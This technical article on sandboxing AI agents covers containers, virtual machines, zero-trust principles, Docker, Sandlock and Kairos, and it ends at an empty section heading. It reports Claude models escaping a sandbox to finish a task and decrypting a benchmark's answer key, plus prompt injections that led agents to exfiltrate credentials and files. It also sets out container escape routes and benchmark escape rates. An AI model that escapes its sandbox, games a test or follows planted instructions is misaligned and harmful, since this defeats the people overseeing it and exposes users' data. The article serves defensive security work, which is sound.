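# Zero-Trust Hypervisors and Container Sandboxes for AI Agents

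## What an agent sandbox protects, and what zero trust adds

An AI agent is a language model with a program that lets it run commands, call tools and act over several steps. Its commands take effect on real machines, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can delete files, leak passwords or attack other systems. Operators therefore run agents inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Most agent sandboxes reuse older technology: containers, which separate programs that share one operating system, and virtual machines, which give each workload its own. Some designs add zero trust, the network security principle that a request's origin is never enough reason to allow it. "Zero-trust hypervisor" is a loose name for some of these combinations.

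### How model output becomes running code

A language model produces only text, and a surrounding program called the harness acts on some of it. When the model writes a request to run a command, in a format the harness recognises, the harness starts the command as a process (a running program) on some machine and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until the task ends. The harness handles file edits and network requests the same way. A command can also run code that neither the model nor the user has read, for example when the agent installs a software package and the installer runs code of its own.

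The harness by itself provides no isolation (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). What a command can reach depends on the machine where it runs and the credentials available to it, meaning passwords, keys and tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission).

Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* attributes harm from agents to careless or malicious users, models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, and outside attackers. Attackers often use prompt injection, in which they plant text where the agent will read it and the agent follows it with its user's privileges. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* gives emails, web pages and documents as typical carriers. A model may also misbehave because it misreads the task, or do something closer to deliberate evasion. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped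 a sandbox to complete a task, and have recognised a benchmark and set about decrypting its answer key.

When a process asks to open the file that holds a cloud password, the operating system receives the same request whether the model made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or set out to steal the password. Sandbox designers therefore plan for the worst case, an attacker who runs code of their own choosing inside the sandbox, since a boundary that holds against such an attacker also holds against a model that is mistaken or misled.

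Without a sandbox, protection depends on the model refusing or the user noticing, and both can fail. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a prompt whose setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and posting the contents to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. The test was hard because the instruction came from the legitimate user and contained nothing unusual for a filter to catch. But on a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in only about 0.1% of single attempts, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw.

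### Where each boundary lies

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and processes, and ordinary programs can use a disk or network card only through it. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree and process list. All containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel. A hypervisor is a layer that runs virtual machines on a host machine and keeps them apart with the processor's help. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel, and an agent running in the guest makes its system calls to that kernel.

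In the diagram below, the double bar marks what hostile code must break through to reach the rest of the machine.

```
Ordinary process:  agent's code -> host kernel -> hardware
Container:         agent's code || host kernel -> hardware
Virtual machine:   agent's code -> guest kernel || hypervisor and host -> hardware
```

The ordinary process has no bar because it has little need to break anything. The kernel lets it open any file the user can open. To escape, code in a container has to find a flaw in the host kernel or a mistake in the container's settings. Code in a virtual machine can take over the guest kernel completely and still have to get past the hypervisor.

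The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is "code in this sandbox cannot read the host's files", the TCB of a container includes the entire host kernel. For a virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor, the software that imitates devices for the guest, and whatever part of the host those two depend on. It does not include the guest kernel, but the TCB for any rule that the guest kernel enforces does. For example, Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms around the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and only two of them would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest.

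How much to trust a TCB depends partly on its size and age. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisors and system-call filters held, while a proxy (a relay for network traffic) written by the company itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it fits the general expectation that years of attacks have already exposed many of the flaws in older components.

### Zero trust

Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine without further checks. Zero trust began as an alternative to this, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the term. The standard reference is now *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-207. It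 defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network regarded as already compromised. Least privilege means the minimum access that the task needs.

Every request in their model meets two functions. A policy decision point decides whether to allow it, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. Beyond the enforcement point lies an "implicit trust zone", where nobody checks again. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint mills about as a trusted person. The aim is to move the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects and so shrink the zone behind it. They set out seven tenets:

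1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a place on the internal network earns no trust.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with least privilege. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy governs access and takes account of the requester's identity, the state of its device and, where useful, its behaviour and circumstances.
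5. The organisation monitors the security of all its equipment and software and trusts none of it inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before allowing access, and re-evaluates trust while the access lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about equipment, traffic and requests, and uses this to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues present these as ideals that a real system may only partly meet. Their definition of "subjects" already includes applications and other non-human requesters, so an agent fits the scheme fairly easily. Applying the scheme to an agent means treating the inside of its sandbox as another compromised network.

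Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which introduced a framework for companies in May of that year, makes this application explicit. It condenses the principle to trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming that a breach has already occurred. For agents, Anthropic asks for identities that rest on cryptography, permissions for each task separately, and protection for the agent's stored memory, since a planted instruction there would return in later sessions. The controls come in three tiers of rising strictness. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), an account by a vendor of access-control software, gives details. On permissions, the lowest tier denies by default and grants access by role, and the highest re-evaluates authorisation at every action. On isolation, the lowest tier requires each service to accept connections only from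 callers that its policy names. A sandbox for each agent arrives in the middle tier, and hardware that protects data even from the host in the top one. (Anthropic's announcement names the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, and Pomerium names them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" alone is ambiguous.)

The framework also adopts "least agency", a term from the security organisation OWASP. The newsletter Resilient Cyber explains it with an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and send email. Each permission is appropriate on its own, but the agent can combine them to email customer records to a stranger. Least agency limits what each tool can do, for example by offering a fixed set of database queries instead of free access to the query language. An operator's ability to enforce these limits depends on where they are implemented. Resilient Cyber distinguishes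 hard boundaries, which the surrounding system enforces whatever the model does, from soft ones, such as a written instruction to ask before deleting files.

### Either one without the other

Isolation limits where code can reach. Zero trust decides whether a particular request goes through. A system can have one and lack the other.

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes zero trust without a sandbox. When an agent calls a tool on a user's behalf, an identity server exchanges the user's token for a new one that works only for that tool, expires soon and records both the user and the agent. Red Hat adds attestation, which is signed evidence that the software at the other end is in a trusted state. This scheme does not confine the agent's process, so hostile code running there could still read the files on the machine, even though it could not use the new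 token for anything else.

Claude Cowork had the opposite gap. Its virtual machine could send traffic only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported an attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic acknowledges that the data left even though the sandbox worked. It then added a second proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so the check now covers who is sending a request as well as where it is going. However, this proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so code that took control of the guest kernel could presumably bypass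 it.

Checks of identity and destination also miss some harm. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is lapsing and pays to renew it. The vendor and amount are acceptable, but the agent's task did not include agreeing to a new contract. Only a policy that refers to the task would stop the payment.

A zero-trust hypervisor can be defined as a layer outside the agent's reach that checks the agent's dealings with the outside world on the assumption that the agent is hostile. Its supervisor applies the policy, holds the credentials and keeps the log, which makes it both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point in NIST's terms. The term "zero-trust hypervisor" is not standard. Some designs that fit the definition rely on a hypervisor in the strict sense, while others, such as Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor, use the word for software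 that checks tool calls without hardware virtualization.

### A stolen token in three situations

An agent assigned to fix a bug might hold a token for the code host, the service that stores the project's source code, so that it can download the code and propose a change. To understand the bug, it reads the issue, a report that anyone could have written. In this example, the issue contains hidden instructions to send the token to an external address. The agent therefore combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" and McKerchar takes as his starting point. How well a design works depends on how much the attacker controls.

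(a) *The issue misleads the agent, but the agent uses only its permissions.* The agent reads the token and sends it out in an ordinary web request. If the sandbox allows traffic only to the code host, the agent might post the token in a public comment there. The attack needs no kernel or hypervisor flaw, so stronger isolation from the host does not help. Rules for outgoing requests help, as does keeping the token out of the sandbox.

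(b) *Hostile code controls everything inside the sandbox.* The issue might lead the agent to install a malicious package, which then takes over every process and, in a virtual machine, the guest kernel. Checks that run inside the sandbox then can't be trusted. The token's safety depends on the outer boundary and on what the supervisor will do in response to deceptive requests.

(c) *The attacker controls the host too.* An intruder or dishonest administrator who controls the host kernel and hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every sandbox and of a supervisor on the same machine. Moving the token from the agent to that supervisor doesn't protect it from this attacker. The remaining protection comes from the processor, as in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields even from the host.

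### Three measures of comparison

Designs differ first in their trust assumptions: what belongs to the TCB, and which of the situations (a), (b) and (c) the protection survives.

Controls also differ in granularity. A coarse rule lets the agent contact the code host, while a finer one limits it to opening a draft proposal in one project there. For files, Claude Cowork offers read-only access, full access, and a mode that allows changes but not deletion. Finer rules leave less room for misuse in situation (a), but somebody has to write them and keep them correct as tasks change.

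The third measure is operational burden, which includes start-up time, memory use, administrative work, and programs that no longer run. Some of these problems appear only in use. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so the company moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers then found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets their administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

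## Docker containers: agents that share one kernel

Docker is a program that runs software in containers. An operator gives it an image, a package holding a program and the files it needs, and Docker starts the program with a restricted view of the machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) observes that much open-source agent software relies on Docker's standard isolation because it is fast and compatible.

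### From a command to the kernel's answer

Suppose an operator called Ana wants the bug-fixing agent to work on a project in her home folder. A cautious way to start its container would be:

```
docker run --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL --user 1000 \
  --memory 2g --pids-limit 256 \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace agent-image
```

This instruction goes to the Docker daemon, a background program that manages all the containers on the machine. The daemon calls a smaller program, runc, which has the kernel set up the restrictions and then starts the container's first process under them. When the model later issues a command to run the project's tests, the harness has Docker start the test program in the same container. The tests and anything they start run under the container's restrictions. Their system calls go to the host kernel without passing through Docker or runc. The kernel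 enforces the restrictions with four mechanisms.

*Namespaces* determine what a process can see. The kernel keeps records of the machine's file tree, running processes and network connections, and a namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. The `-v` option mounts Ana's project folder, making it appear in the container's file tree as `/workspace`. If a malicious installer tries to open `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, the kernel looks for that path in the container's tree and returns the usual error for a missing file. Ana's browser does not appear in the container's process list, so code in the container cannot stop it. With `--network none`, the container can connect only to itself.

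*Control groups*, or cgroups, limit the resources a container's processes can use. The container above can use up to two gigabytes of memory and run up to 256 processes, so a faulty test that keeps starting copies of itself hits the limit instead of freezing the machine. Cgroups help protect against attacks and accidents that exhaust a shared resource, but according to Docker, they don't stop one container from accessing another's data.

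*Capabilities* divide up the powers of root, the administrator account on Linux. One capability allows a process to change network settings, and another allows it to load modules, which are pieces of code, into the kernel. By default, Docker removes all capabilities except a short list that containers commonly need, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes those too. A process can then be root inside the container and still be unable to load a kernel module. The `--user 1000` option runs the process as a user other than root. Root in the container normally has the same user number as root on the host. Docker can map it to an unprivileged number, but this feature is off by default.

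*Seccomp* filters system calls before the kernel acts on them. Docker's default filter lists the permitted calls and blocks around 44 of more than 300. Docker describes it as "moderately protective" because it also has to let most applications run. A blocked call returns an error to the program that made it. The filter can block actions that the other mechanisms would allow. Datadog's *Container security fundamentals part 6* gives the example of a publicly known kernel flaw from 2022, catalogued as CVE-2022-0185. The attack depended on a system call that Docker's default filter blocks.

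### What has to work correctly

The trusted computing base of Ana's container includes the host kernel, the Docker daemon, runc, the configuration she chose, and the processor.

The kernel enforces all four mechanisms, so an attacker who takes control of it can switch them all off together. A Docker security guide from O'Reilly therefore calls the shared kernel a "single point of failure". Docker answers part of this concern by pointing to the age of the namespace code, which entered Linux by July 2008 and has since run on a great many production systems. That is a fair argument for trusting namespaces, but a weaker one for trusting the rest of the kernel, and code in a container can reach any part of the kernel that lies behind a permitted system call. The default filter permits more than 250 calls, some of which give access to many parts of the kernel. The call that opens a network connection,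 for example, gives access to dozens of protocols, including some that hardly anyone uses.

The operator has to trust the daemon as much as the kernel. It runs as root unless the operator chooses "rootless" mode, and it will mount any host folder in a container on request. Anyone who can send it instructions therefore has roughly the powers of an administrator, so the agent must not have access to its control socket, the file through which programs send it instructions.

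Docker Desktop, the version for Macs and Windows, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, so an attacker who broke out of a container would first land in the virtual machine. The virtual machine can still access any folders the user has shared with it.

None of this protects against situation (c), where the attacker controls the host.

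### Kernel flaws, runtime flaws and misconfiguration

A container's isolation can fail because of a fault in the kernel or in the software that sets up the container, or because a setting grants too much access. Each cause needs a different remedy, and fixing one does not protect against the others.

Docker calls patching the kernel "the real fix" for CVE-2026-31431, a recent kernel flaw known as "Copy Fail". It also tightened the default filters in version 29.4.3 of its engine so that containers could no longer easily reach the faulty code. An operator can install that version by restarting Docker, whereas installing a new kernel usually means restarting the host and interrupting every container on it. The new filters help until the operator can patch the kernel, but they protect only against the flaw that Docker knew about when it wrote them.

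Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 kernel flaws have been published since the start of 2026, according to the security company Depthfirst, which concludes that containers "are no longer a security boundary". Depthfirst sells AI security tools, and the count is a poor measure of the danger. The kernel's maintainers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the flaws lie in drivers and features that a container cannot reach. Cybernews' main example, CVE-2026-72018, requires the capability to administer networks, which Docker withholds by default, so it mainly threatens containers that an operator has given extra privileges. Depthfirst is more persuasive when it complains that major Linux distributions are slow to pass on the kernel's fixes, which can leave a machine vulnerable long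 after a flaw is public. Attackers may also need less time than before, since the company XBOW found CVE-2026-72018 with an AI system that did most of the work itself.

Patching the kernel does not fix a flaw in runc. An advisory posted to the Openwall (2025) mailing list on 5 November described three serious runc flaws, including CVE-2025-31133, that could each let code break out of a container completely. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that they affected far more than Docker, because runc is also the default for the container tools Podman and Kubernetes. The remedy was to update runc, and SecurityWeek's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* reported that fixed versions were out. The maintainers had warned software vendors about three weeks before the advisory, which gave them time to prepare.

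Misconfiguration can expose the host even when Docker has no bugs and works as documented. If Ana mounted her whole disk instead of one project folder, the container could change any file on the host. No update can fix this, so somebody has to review the settings, or the agent software has to refuse dangerous ones. Such mistakes are easy to make with agents because when an agent can't find a file, the quickest fix is to mount a larger folder.

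SandboxEscapeBench, a test that Marchand and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measures how well models find and exploit these kinds of faults. Across 18 scenarios, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. The newer Claude Mythos Preview, which had a much larger budget for each attempt, escaped at least once in every scenario. The researchers had deliberately put a known weakness into each scenario and told the models to escape, and nobody was watching for an attack. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained container. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, adds that the benchmark measures how well a model exploits an existing weakness but doesn't measure how many weaknesses a given sandbox has. The benchmark covers only Docker-type containers,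 so it cannot show how much better a virtual machine would do.

The result still matters because the easiest scenarios resemble misconfigurations that occur in developers' tools and hastily built agent prototypes. Operators who make these errors can no longer assume that an agent will miss them.

### What a container's rules can express

Docker's controls apply to whole folders, processes and networks. Ana can leave a folder out, mount it read-only or mount it with write access. Her basic network choice is between no connection and a fairly open one, because containers on Docker's default network can reach the internet and each other. To allow only the code host, she has to add a firewall or proxy outside the container.

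Every process in a container has access to the same folders and network. A package installer can therefore open the same files as the agent's editing tool, unless someone restricts individual processes with a mechanism such as Linux's Landlock.

These limits matter most for the token in the running example. With `--network none` the agent cannot contact the code host, so Ana connects the container to a network and mounts a file that contains the token. When the agent proposes its fix, the version-control program git reads the token from the file and sends it to the code host. A malicious package can read the same file and send the token to an attacker. Until the token is sent, the kernel receives the same requests from processes with the same permissions, so it cannot distinguish use from theft. Seccomp cannot help, because it can check which system call a program makes and some simple values,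 but not the name of the file. A read-only mount prevents the package from changing the token, but not from reading it.

A firewall that allows connections only to the code host would block a direct transfer to the attacker's server, but not the public comment in situation (a), which is sent over an encrypted connection to a permitted address.

The dependable way to protect the token is to keep it out of the container. Anthropic points out that nobody can extract credentials from a sandbox that never contained them, whatever the cause of the attempt. Docker's own product for agents, Docker Sandboxes, works this way. *Run OpenClaw Securely in Docker Sandboxes* (Docker, 2026) describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the keys for model services to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. Docker also runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, rather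 than an ordinary container.

### OpenClaw's optional containers

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can run commands and edit files on the user's computer. Its central process, the Gateway, runs on the host, connects to the chat services and holds the credentials. The tools that run commands and edit files can run in containers, but sandboxing is off by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains this default by describing the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Unless that operator changes the settings, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval.

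Users who turn on sandboxing in OpenClaw can apply it to every conversation or to all except the main one. By default, an agent's sandboxed conversations share one container, but another setting gives each conversation, or session, its own. With separate containers, if a message in a group chat leads the agent to download a malicious script, the script stays out of the containers for the user's other conversations, unless the containers all mount the same working folder with write access.

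The containers start with strict settings, much like Ana's: no network, no capabilities, a read-only file system and a non-root user. At first they can access only a separate working folder made for the sandbox. OpenClaw refuses to mount Docker's control socket, important system folders and the usual places for credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It checks each path again after following any links in it, so a link with a harmless name cannot lead to a forbidden folder. The containers also do not inherit the host's environment variables, where many programs keep their keys. If a tool needs a key, the user has to pass it in explicitly, and any code in that container can then read it.

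Users will probably loosen some of these settings, because installing a package inside the container requires a network connection, a writable file system and the root user, and the defaults rule out all three. Preparing an image with the packages already installed takes more work but keeps the restrictions. Users can also exempt particular tools, which then run on the host. Because the protection depends on these choices, OpenClaw provides one command that prints the current configuration and another that looks for dangerous settings. The second command also detects when someone has configured a container but left sandboxing itself turned off.

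OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the feature as "not a perfect security boundary". It says the feature materially limits access to files and processes "when the model does something dumb". This claim covers mistakes, not determined attackers. OpenClaw's security guidance also assumes a trusted host and says that one Gateway cannot separate users who distrust each other. Anyone allowed to message a shared agent can steer every tool the agent may use. The Gateway is part of the trusted computing base because it holds the credentials and starts the containers through Docker's daemon, so an attacker who took it over would not need to break out of a container.

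### The case for containers

Starting a container means starting a process with some extra restrictions. No second operating system has to boot, so an operator can create a fresh container for each task and delete it afterwards. Many containers fit on one machine because they share its kernel and each needs little memory beyond what its programs use. But the guide from O'Reilly notes that running more applications on a system increases the risk that one of them has a flaw that leads to a breakout. After a breakout, the attacker can reach all the others.

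Docker is also practical because its image format is a widely used standard. Many software projects already include instructions for building an image in which their tests run, so an agent can use the same image as the human developers. The agent's programs seldom need changes because they run on a real Linux kernel. A substitute such as gVisor has to reproduce the kernel's behaviour and may not support everything.

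A container is enough protection against many ordinary mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong system folder, it damages only its own container, which the operator can replace in moments. Even if it misreads its task, it cannot edit files that nobody mounted in the container. The project folder is still exposed because the agent needs permission to change it. Ana should therefore give the agent a copy or keep the project's history somewhere else.

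Docker concludes that its containers are "by default, quite secure", especially when the processes inside do not run as root. On the same page, it warns that the default capabilities and mounts may not isolate a container completely, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Docker's conclusion makes most sense for applications such as web servers, where an attacker must first find a way to run code in the container. An agent's container runs code on request, as Marchand and colleagues stress, and some of that code may come from strangers, so an attacker can skip that step.

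The damage from a container escape depends on what else the kernel protects. An escape could expose every personal file on a laptop, but it gains the attacker much less on a virtual machine that serves one agent and holds nothing else of value. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance that Marchand and colleagues cite, considers hypervisor isolation the bare minimum and recommends using containers inside the virtual machine to remove privileges that the workload does not need.

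## Sandlock: detailed rules without a virtual machine

Sandlock is an open-source Linux program that runs a command, and anything the command starts, under a set of rules specific to that command. It needs no image, daemon or administrator rights. Wang and Zheng (2026) present it as a tool for agents that run many short commands on a developer's own computer, where the developer also keeps keys and private files. Cong Wang has a commercial interest in the approach. The listing for his conference talk (Wang, 2026) names him as founder and chief executive of Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock.

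### How Sandlock enforces a rule

Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules, such as whether a command may read Ana's key folder, before the command starts. Other rules, such as allowing connections only to approved hosts, depend on the address the program supplies when it tries to connect. To handle these, Sandlock runs a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. Sandlock divides the work among three kernel mechanisms.

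Landlock lets a process permanently give up "ambient rights", such as access to all of its user's files (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Sandlock gives Landlock a list of folders that the command may read or write, and Landlock blocks access to all others. Landlock can also limit which network ports the command connects to, and it prevents the command from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox. Its rules only add restrictions, so a badly written rule cannot give access to a file that Linux's ordinary permissions protect (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*).

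Sandlock also uses *seccomp*, the system-call filter that Docker uses, to block calls that Landlock has no rules for, and the operator can block more. According to workshop slides from the Landlock (2025) project, seccomp cannot identify files, so it cannot replace Landlock. Docker's filter permits only the calls on its list, whereas Sandlock's permits every call not on its block list. Hostile code in Sandlock may therefore be able to reach more of the kernel than it could from a Docker container.

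*Seccomp user notification* pauses a system call and passes it to the supervisor. When a program tries to connect somewhere, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the list of approved hosts and makes the connection itself. Because the supervisor uses its own copy, another part of the program cannot swap in an attacker's address after the check. Sandlock looks up the approved host names once, at the start, so an attacker cannot redirect a name later. A long-running command would presumably lose its connection if the real service moved to a new address.

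Sandlock can also check the method and path of a web request, such as whether it fetches a page or posts to one. The supervisor sends these requests through a local proxy, which reads their headers. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the operator has to create a certificate and make the programs in the sandbox trust it. Without the certificate, Sandlock can control only which host and port the traffic goes to. (Wang's conference listing promises inspection of encrypted traffic with no set-up, so this step may since have become easier.)

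A command that breaks a rule usually gets an error and keeps running. Calls to open a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden host fail. If the command starts too many processes, the kernel returns a "try again later" error. Exceeding the memory limit, however, ends the process. Sandlock also refuses any call it cannot check safely. The agent sees these errors in the command's output and can try something else, so the rules have to withstand repeated attempts.

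### Two sets of rules for one bug fix

In the running example, Ana's agent needs to test its fix and then send it to the code host. Only sending it requires the token. Ana can leave the harness outside Sandlock and have it start each command under its own rules. The options below follow Sandlock's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026). The host names and scripts are invented.

```
# Install packages and run the tests
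sandlock run --dry-run --workdir . -w . -w /tmp \
  -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 -r /bin -r /etc \
  --net-allow packages.example:443 \
  -P 256 --clean-env -- ./install-and-test.sh

# Send the finished fix
sandlock run -w . -r /home/ana/.code-token \
  -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 -r /bin -r /etc \
  --http-allow "* code.example/ana/project.git/*" \
  --http-allow "POST code.example/api/ana/project/proposals" \
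  --http-ca /home/ana/ca/cert.pem --http-key /home/ana/ca/key.pem \
  --clean-env -- send-fix
```

The `-r` option allows reading and `-w` allows writing. The test command can read the project and the system folders, but not the token or the rest of Ana's home folder. It can contact only the package site. With `--dry-run`, Sandlock captures changes to the project, lists them and then discards them, so a malicious package cannot leave anything behind there.

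The `send-fix` script can read the token, but it can only exchange code with one project and open a proposal there. The proxy would block an attempt to post a comment, because comments have a different path. A rule that named only the host could not block comments while allowing proposals, and Docker warns that its own network filter has this weakness.

The harness has to choose the rules for each command, since an agent that could choose for itself would run everything under the second set. Ana also has to keep the agent's editing tool out of the project's `.git` folder, where git keeps small scripts called hooks that it can run. If the tool wrote a hook there, git would run it during `send-fix`, when the token is readable. The hook could then copy the token into the project's code and send it to the code host by the permitted route. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this kind of problem, noting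 that Sandlock enforces the separation an operator specifies but cannot check whether that separation is sound.

An operator can also write a function that tightens the rules while a command runs, for example by cutting off the network once the installer has finished and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names for this, because hostile code can rename a program. A malicious installer could also keep its network access by never starting the tests.

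### Speed and security tests

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. They ran the same programs in Sandlock, in Docker and unconfined, but did not test a virtual machine. Redis, in the table, is a database that handles many small requests.

| Test | Unconfined | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trivial command `echo` | 1–2 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times as long as Sandlock |
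| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unconfined rate |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | roughly three times as long |
| Round trip of a small message, with the supervisor checking each send | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The difference in start-up time matters if every command gets a new sandbox, as in Ana's policy. It matters much less if the harness runs all the commands in one container, but then every command has the same access.

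The Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel enforces without asking the supervisor about each request, so it provides little evidence about the overhead of detailed network rules. The last row does measure the supervisor's work, which adds 35 millionths of a second per round trip. That is negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Wang and Zheng give no figures for the web proxy or for capturing file changes.

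Sandlock behaved as intended in all ten security checks. It blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders, refused a connection to an unlisted host, kept an unauthorized command out of a private folder, and enforced limits on processes and memory. The remaining checks confirmed that permitted actions still worked. The results show that the rules work in ordinary use, but nobody tried to break out of the sandbox, and the checks included neither a kernel exploit nor a language model following planted instructions.

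Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng leave a wider study of compatibility for later. Sandlock does not start on Linux kernels older than 6.12.

### Kairos: holding an action until its effect is clear

Git hooks are difficult to handle with any rule that requires an immediate decision, because many projects install them for good reasons and a malicious hook may look harmless until it runs. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can postpone the decision.

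In Kairos, the agent runs in a microVM, and a monitor on the host handles its file changes and web requests. The operator's policy names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to that destination. It blocks actions the policy forbids and holds the rest.

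The agent keeps working while the monitor holds its file changes and web requests. The monitor applies a held file change to a copy that only the agent sees, and it answers a held web request with a stand-in reply. If a new hook runs and tries to send a key to an unknown recipient, that attempt is evidence against the hook. A second language model or a person reviews the record, and the monitor then commits or discards the held changes. The monitor cannot hold a request when the agent needs the real reply, such as a page fetch, so the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out.

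Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with Kairos. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have held, completion fell to 42.7% with no measurable gain in security. Holding actions instead of refusing them therefore kept the agent useful, and the policy provided most of the protection.

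AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these figures measure the monitor's decisions and not the microVM. On a related benchmark, where the attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The monitor recognises sensitive data by matching text, so an agent that encoded a key could get it past the check. Sandlock can also hold and discard file changes, but it can't do the same for network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest adding this as a future extension.

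### Does policy matter more than a separate kernel?

Wang and Zheng's examples of harm include an agent deleting the wrong files, reading a private key or contacting an attacker's server. None of these requires a kernel flaw. If most harm is of this kind, it comes from access the operator left open, and detailed rules will prevent more of it than a separate kernel would. Wang and Zheng make this case only for a developer's own machine. They exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and say that for hostile workloads from different customers, "a microVM remains the right answer".

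Situation (a), in which a planted instruction misleads the agent, shows that an agent needs detailed rules even inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine with the token mounted inside it would not stop the agent from posting the token in a public comment. Under Ana's Sandlock rules, the test command cannot open the token file, and `send-fix` cannot post the comment. But this protection comes from dividing access between commands, which Ana could also do with two virtual machines or by keeping the token with a supervisor outside one, so the example does not show that the virtual machine is unnecessary.

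In situation (b), hostile code controls everything inside the sandbox. Sandlock's rules still hold against a malicious package that has no kernel exploit, because the package controls neither the kernel nor the supervisor. With a working exploit, the package can turn off Landlock and seccomp and take over the supervisor. It can then read the token, Ana's other keys and her browser data. In a virtual machine, the same exploit would expose only what Ana had mounted there, unless the package also got past the hypervisor.

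Some developers also doubt that agents need a new kind of sandbox. In *Agent security is just security*, Walters (2026) argues that containers have let operators share one file and withhold another for over a decade, and that Landlock works best inside a container or virtual machine, though he thinks agents probably do need new tools for credentials. He was responding to a different Landlock-based tool, two months before Wang and Zheng's paper. His argument is strong for file access, since Ana could give two containers different folders. It is weaker for rules about web paths, which Docker's basic settings cannot express, and for commands that take less time to run than a container takes to start.

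Jarkko Sakkinen, who develops another Landlock-based sandbox called Landstrip, recommends using detailed rules to protect files in the home folder and putting a disposable container around them, preferably one that uses gVisor.

Wang and Zheng have shown that detailed rules can add little enough overhead to apply to every command. They give examples of harm from permitted access but no count of incidents, so they have not shown that it causes most of the harm. Other evidence makes the claim plausible. Hempel and colleagues note that several published attacks on agents used only permissions that the agent already had, and the Claude Cowork upload worked the same way. The case for a separate kernel rests on the steady discovery of kernel flaws and on models' growing skill at exploiting them, though Walters adds no measurements of his own. Hempel and colleagues call isolation necessary but insufficient,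 and Kairos combines it with detailed policy. An operator can do the same by running Sandlock inside a virtual machine that serves one agent.

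## gVisor: a healthcare company's zero-trust deployment on containers

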